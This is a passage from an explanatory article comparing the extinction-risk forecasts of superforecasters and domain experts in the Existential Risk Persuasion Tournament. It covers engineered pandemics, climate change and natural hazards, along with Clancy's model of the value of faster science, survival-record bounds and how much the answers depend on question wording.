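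A similar result appears in a later paper, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which estimates yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed it gave similar medians. The sample is small, but forecasters may agree more easily when they all have to estimate the same narrow quantity.

### What the gap does to a decision

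Clancy, a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the XPT forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress is good. The model compares the world as it is with one where science pauses for a year. The pause makes later generations slightly poorer and less healthy, but it also delays by a year the time when small groups can make pathogens worse than any in nature.

If one counts only deaths and ignores extinction, science remains worthwhile in the model under both the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts. It stops being worthwhile if the new dangers raise everyone's yearly risk of death by more than about 0.13% to 0.15%. Clancy derives an increase of 0.0021% from the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.0385%, 18 times as much, from the experts'. Both are well below the threshold.

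Clancy spreads each group's forecast of extinction from an engineered pandemic over the years after about 2037, when the model's dangerous period begins. This gives a yearly risk of 0.00016% for superforecasters and 0.02286% for experts. The expert rate is 143 times the superforecaster rate, compared with 100 times in the raw medians, because Clancy assumes that engineered pandemics can't happen once AI has transformed the economy. The expert figures include a 25% chance of such a transformation by 2100, so the same pandemic risk is spread over fewer possible futures, which raises the yearly rate. That 25% comes from the tournament's AI experts, not its biorisk experts.

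Whether to speed up science then depends on how much the distant future is worth. Under the more realistic version of the model and the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth about 3% of a year of humanity's present welfare, but bringing the danger forward by a year adds a 0.00016% chance of losing the long-run future. The benefit equals the expected loss if that future is worth about 19,000 years of present welfare (3% divided by 0.00016%). On the experts' figures, the break-even point is only 95 years. Someone who expects civilisation to flourish for a thousand years should speed up science if the superforecasters are right, but not if the experts are.

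Clancy gives the superforecasters a three-in-four chance of being closer to the truth than the experts. One reason is that the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Another is that participants who worried about AI also worried more about asteroids and volcanoes, which looks like general pessimism, and pessimists may be drawn to studying disasters. Superforecasters have also learned from seeing how their past forecasts turned out, but those forecasts were on short-run questions, where predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right.

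Clancy's third reason is a 2014 study in which specialists estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and their lowest to 1.23. One attack occurred, which is closer to the lower total, but if the true average were 2.75, a decade would still have one attack or none about a quarter of the time.

Later results have weakened the case for trusting superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were equally accurate on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that participants' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk.

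Clancy concludes that faster science is very probably good. Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and an even chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by producing defences sooner. Multiplying 25% by 50% twice leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. Clancy declines to turn that into a final calculation, and recommends funding faster science and pandemic protection separately.

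### Why the ranking differs from Ord's

Ord gave a 3.3% chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over a century, and 0.01% from natural ones. The XPT's experts gave about a third of his figure for engineered pandemics and the same figure for natural ones. Superforecasters gave about 1/330 of his figure for engineered pandemics and less than a fifth of his figure for natural ones.

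Ord's broader definition can't easily explain a gap of that size, because superforecasters who shared his view of the risk would have to think permanent collapse several hundred times as likely as extinction. Earlier estimates don't help in choosing between his figure and theirs, since they range from Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01% in 2015 to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2.05% in 2008. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of blog posts, argues that Ord gives too little support for either of his pandemic figures. The XPT's extinction forecasts came with no written support, so the same criticism applies to them.

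Hadshar's comparison for the institute also shows that the superforecasters and Ord ranked the two dangers in opposite order. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 30 times the risk from nuclear war. The superforecasters' nuclear figure is close to Ord's, so nearly all of the difference comes from their low figure for pathogens.

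The forecast for engineered pathogens is also less settled than the nuclear one. If FRI had used only the survey before the tournament, in which superforecasters gave engineered pathogens 0.1%, pathogens would have ranked slightly above the final nuclear forecast of 0.074%.

Williams writes that every group, including the domain experts, considered pathogens less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The specialists' medians don't support this, since biorisk experts gave pathogens 1.01% and nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 0.55%. Ord also ranks pathogens above nuclear weapons, but the experts' medians come from two small groups, each judging its own subject.

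### Later forecasts

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) returned to the subject with a larger panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people in 2028. The median was 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it when FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it in April 2025.

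The panel thought safeguards could remove most of the risk added by AI. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% if AI models also had built-in protections against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

These forecasts make the XPT experts' forecasts look high. By Clancy's conversion, the XPT experts gave a yearly risk of 0.18% before 2030 for an engineered pathogen that kills 80 million people. The 2025 panel's baseline for an epidemic that kills 100,000 was only 0.3%. Both can be right only if more than half of such epidemics would kill 80 million. The panel gave 1.5% if AI became as capable as it turned out to be. With that figure, the share falls to about one in eight, which is easier to believe but still high.

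The most recent forecasts come from AIRO, a regularly updated dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading AI models and was introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In September 2026 the models' median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 19%, close to the XPT experts' 20%. A panel of human experts had given 10% in May and June, close to the XPT superforecasters' 9%. AIRO also tracks epidemics caused by people, but its thresholds count illness and economic damage as well as deaths. An outbreak that cost $220 billion would count even if hardly anyone died, as would one that killed 100,000 people.

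## What did they forecast for climate change and natural hazards, and how do the forecasts compare with data?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) left questions about catastrophe and extinction from climate change out of the XPT on the advice of experts, who thought the effects would come too slowly to kill 10% of people within five years. It asked about temperatures and clean technology instead. Two of those forecasts already have outcomes, which FRI has published.

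| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100, compared with 1850–1900 | 2.6 °C | 2.55 °C | Open |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ removed by direct air capture, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The temperature forecasts are close to what climate scientists expect. In an October 2024 survey described by Octagon AI, a market-analysis site, more than 200 authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a median estimate of 2.7 °C for 2100. Because this compares one forecast with another, it can't show that either is right.

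Both groups were too optimistic about technology, and the domain experts made the larger error both times. Hydrogen cost more than twice what the experts expected. Direct air capture, in which machines pull CO₂ out of ordinary air, removed a sixtieth of what the experts forecast and about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters did. These errors make almost no difference to the climate. The world emitted about 35 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2020. At that rate, the amount captured in 2024 equals roughly nine seconds of emissions, and the experts' forecast would have equalled nine minutes. But the errors show that specialists can be the more optimistic group about their own subject.

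### Two estimates of extinction from climate change

Ord gave a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from climate change over a century. The missing figure could also come from *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022), a study Good Judgment ran in the same summer as the XPT. Good Judgment is a company that grew out of Tetlock's earlier forecasting project. Its superforecasters gave a 1% chance that climate change would be a cause of human extinction by 2100, and 3% by 2300. Ten subject specialists commented on the forecasts halfway through the study.

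The 1% is ten times Ord's figure, but the two figures are for different questions. Good Judgment Open's *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022), the version on the company's public forecasting site, defines a cause as something necessary for extinction but not necessarily sufficient. If a drought leads two nuclear powers into a war that kills everyone, climate change counts as a cause as long as the war would not have happened without it. It also counts if warming weakens humanity so much that a volcanic eruption then causes extinction. Ord would classify the first case under nuclear war and the second under supervolcanoes. One can therefore add his climate figure to his other figures, but adding Good Judgment's 1% to the XPT's nuclear forecast would count some of the same wars twice.

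One Good Judgment forecaster worked through the broader question by estimating the chance of extinction from each danger and the share of those extinctions that would not happen without climate change.

| Danger | Extinction by 2100 | Share needing climate change | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| AI | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
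| Nanotechnology | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Natural risks | 0.01% | 30% | 0.003% |
| Unknown dangers | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Total | | | 0.048% |

The shares are guesses, but the method makes it easy to see where the total comes from. The rows for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, AI and natural hazards add up to about 0.013% if the first column uses the XPT superforecasters' medians. Good Judgment's 1% is much harder to reconcile with the XPT. The median XPT superforecaster gave 1% to extinction from all causes, so both can be right only if climate change is necessary in practically every case of extinction.

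The 1% also poorly represents what most of Good Judgment's forecasters believed. Nearly all of them answered between 0 and 1%, and the median among those was 0.00055%, about 1,800 times lower than the published aggregate. One person gave 10%. For 2300, 21 of 26 forecasters answered between 0 and 1%, with a median of 0.05%, four gave between 2% and 5%, and one gave 55%. The mean of all 26 answers is about 3%, and the 55% answer alone accounts for more than two of those three percentage points.

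Most of the forecasters thought climate change was unlikely to cause human extinction. They argued that people already live in very different climates and that some regions would stay habitable for longer than others. One forecaster cited model runs in which large areas become deadly to mammals only after more than 6 °C of warming. Another imagined 50,000 to 100,000 people surviving even the worst case. Some added that humans would probably live on more than one planet by 2100, but that argument is weak by the XPT's own forecasts, since the median superforecaster gave a self-sustaining space colony only a 3% chance by then.

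Forecasters who gave higher figures worried about conflict over scarce resources between countries with increasingly dangerous weapons, and about feedbacks that climate models may leave out, such as methane from thawing permafrost. The XPT's other questions could partly capture the risk of conflict. The feedbacks are a direct risk of the kind Ord was estimating, and neither the XPT nor Good Judgment's aggregate gives a separate number for that risk.

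### Natural hazards and the record of survival

Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same median probability, about 0.004%, that an asteroid, a supervolcano or another cause outside human control would drive humans extinct by 2100. The question excluded natural pathogens.

The superforecasters' exact median was 0.0043%. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 1 in 1.8 million a year. Ord's total for natural risks, which also leaves out pandemics, is 1 in 10,000 over a century, or 1 in a million a year. His figure is nearly twice as high, but it covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, so the two estimates are consistent.

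The length of time humans have survived provides some evidence to compare these numbers with. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use it to estimate how high the natural risk could be. If the yearly risk *μ* is constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the genus *Homo* for about two million. A value of *μ* is implausible if it would have made survival for that long very unlikely.

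| Survival record | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving that long | Same risk from 2022 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in a million | 0.56% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.09% |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.009% |

The superforecasters' estimate of the yearly risk is about half the lowest of these limits. It is therefore consistent with the data, but so would be a forecast of one in a billion, because the method gives only an upper limit. Ord's estimate is also consistent with the limits, but this is weaker support because he helped write the paper.

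Survivorship bias could make these limits too low. Only a species that has survived can date its own fossils, so perhaps the risk was high and our ancestors were lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of science. If this depends on a single step whose timing is random, the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. Under a high extinction rate, the few species that survived long enough would mostly be those that developed quickly, so their histories would be short, whereas ours is long.

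The argument fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every species able to ask the question would then have survived at least that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible. They point out that some African communities were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before this became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This makes a fixed timetable hard to believe, although it doesn't prove that science could also have developed early.

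Other weaknesses matter more for the comparison with the XPT. The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen, but modern conditions could make an old hazard worse. For example, a country could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The lowest limit is based on the survival of the whole genus, even though several of its species, including the Neanderthals, died out. Finally, the XPT counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, and early humans could have fallen below that number and recovered without changing the record of survival.

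Another check on the forecasts is how often the hazards occur. Asteroids at least 1 km across have hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which implies a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact per century. But astronomers have now tracked most asteroids of that size, and Ord puts the chance for the coming century at 1 in 120,000. Few such impacts would kill everyone. Stellar explosions close enough to do serious damage happen at most about once every 100 million years.

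Most of the superforecasters' 1 in 1.8 million must therefore come from supervolcanoes and hazards nobody has thought of. Estimates of how often an eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once every 17,000 years to once every 1.1 million. If supervolcanoes supplied the whole risk, about one in a hundred of these eruptions would have to cause extinction on the first estimate, and three in five on the second. Three in five is very hard to believe, because archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened about 74,000 years ago. One in a hundred may also be too high, but it is not obviously wrong.

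### Were the experts just gloomier?

Karger sees the agreement on natural hazards as evidence that experts were not gloomier than superforecasters about everything. Some of the tournament's other answers support this. Williams reports that both groups gave about a 6% chance that, by 2100, world production of primary crops would fall by at least 70% within three years. Experts expected 55% of people to live under autocracy in 2100, while superforecasters expected 65.5%. Experts gave a 12.5% chance of a space colony by 2100, about four times the superforecasters' figure. The climate experts were also too optimistic about clean technology.

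The experts' median date for human extinction was the year 6261, while the superforecasters' was the year 15,000. The experts also expected fewer future births, 135 billion compared with 500 billion. Biorisk experts put the chance of natural pathogens causing extinction at more than five times the superforecasters' estimate. Clancy noted a link between worry about AI and worry about asteroids, which also suggests that temperament affects the forecasts.

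The two groups' medians on natural hazards may also be close simply because both groups relied on the same few sources. FRI recruited no group of asteroid or volcano specialists, and everyone could look up the same published frequencies and Ord's estimate. Individual superforecasters still differed by several orders of magnitude.

A modest version of Karger's inference holds, since the experts clearly didn't raise every estimate. But they could still be too pessimistic only on questions about human survival, and mostly on those with little data to constrain their estimates, such as questions about nuclear winter, engineered pathogens and AI.

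### What the resolved questions can tell us

The Forecasting Research Institute found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 outcomes, out of 172 questions, including the hydrogen and air-capture results. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, with an average score that would have put them at about the third percentile of participants.

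Superforecasters and experts had similar overall scores but made different mistakes. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, while domain experts gave it 24.6%. Climate experts were less accurate than superforecasters on both clean-technology questions.

Individual participants did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. This mildly supports the XPT's practice of reporting medians, though it is less helpful for assessing forecasts of extinction, which has no trend to continue.

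Forecasters' short-run accuracy doesn't show whose long-run forecasts to trust, since its correlations with their views on risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This could be because skill at forecasting the next few years has little to do with skill at judging extinction risk, or because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well.

We also learn little about which group is right when an unlikely event doesn't happen. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9%, and experts put it at 20%. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of three years without a catastrophe is 99.6% under the superforecasters' forecast and 99.1% under the experts'. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should, after three years without a catastrophe, give the superforecasters a 50.1% chance of being right.

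Even a century without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about which group is right. The superforecasters put the chance of no catastrophe by 2100 at 91% and the experts put it at 80%, so someone who started with equal confidence in both groups would end up only 53% confident in the superforecasters. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, making that person about 69% confident in the experts. The resolved questions can therefore reveal poor forecasts of hydrogen prices, but they provide almost no evidence about who is right on extinction.

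### How much depends on the wording

Another problem with the smallest forecasts is that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. FRI asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, FRI first gave ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked respondents to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

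The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Neither set of answers seems carefully considered. The public's second estimate for extinction from all causes is more than 600 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate for natural hazards alone.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which one mattered. Odds may make people think of lotteries, while percentages may make them think of weather forecasts and elections, where most numbers lie between 5% and 95%. Or respondents may have picked a number near the examples. Giving the same examples as percentages, or asking for odds with only everyday examples, would help separate the two effects.

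An FRI employee has suggested, in a personal capacity, that the tournament's participants were probably less sensitive to the wording than the public, because most experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but FRI tested the effect of wording only on the public. The effect on the public was so large that one a thousand times weaker would still change a forecast by a factor of 750.

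These forecasts are therefore too imprecise for the difference between 0.0018% and 0.0043%, or the second digit of either, to mean much. Natural hazards are the best case for forecasting such small probabilities, because the fossil record and the frequency of impacts and eruptions limit how high a sensible forecast can be. Forecasts for engineered pathogens have no such check, and the superforecasters' median fell tenfold between two surveys that used the same format. If asking for odds would lower experts' answers more than superforecasters', the way FRI asked the question about engineered pathogens could explain part of the hundredfold gap between the groups.
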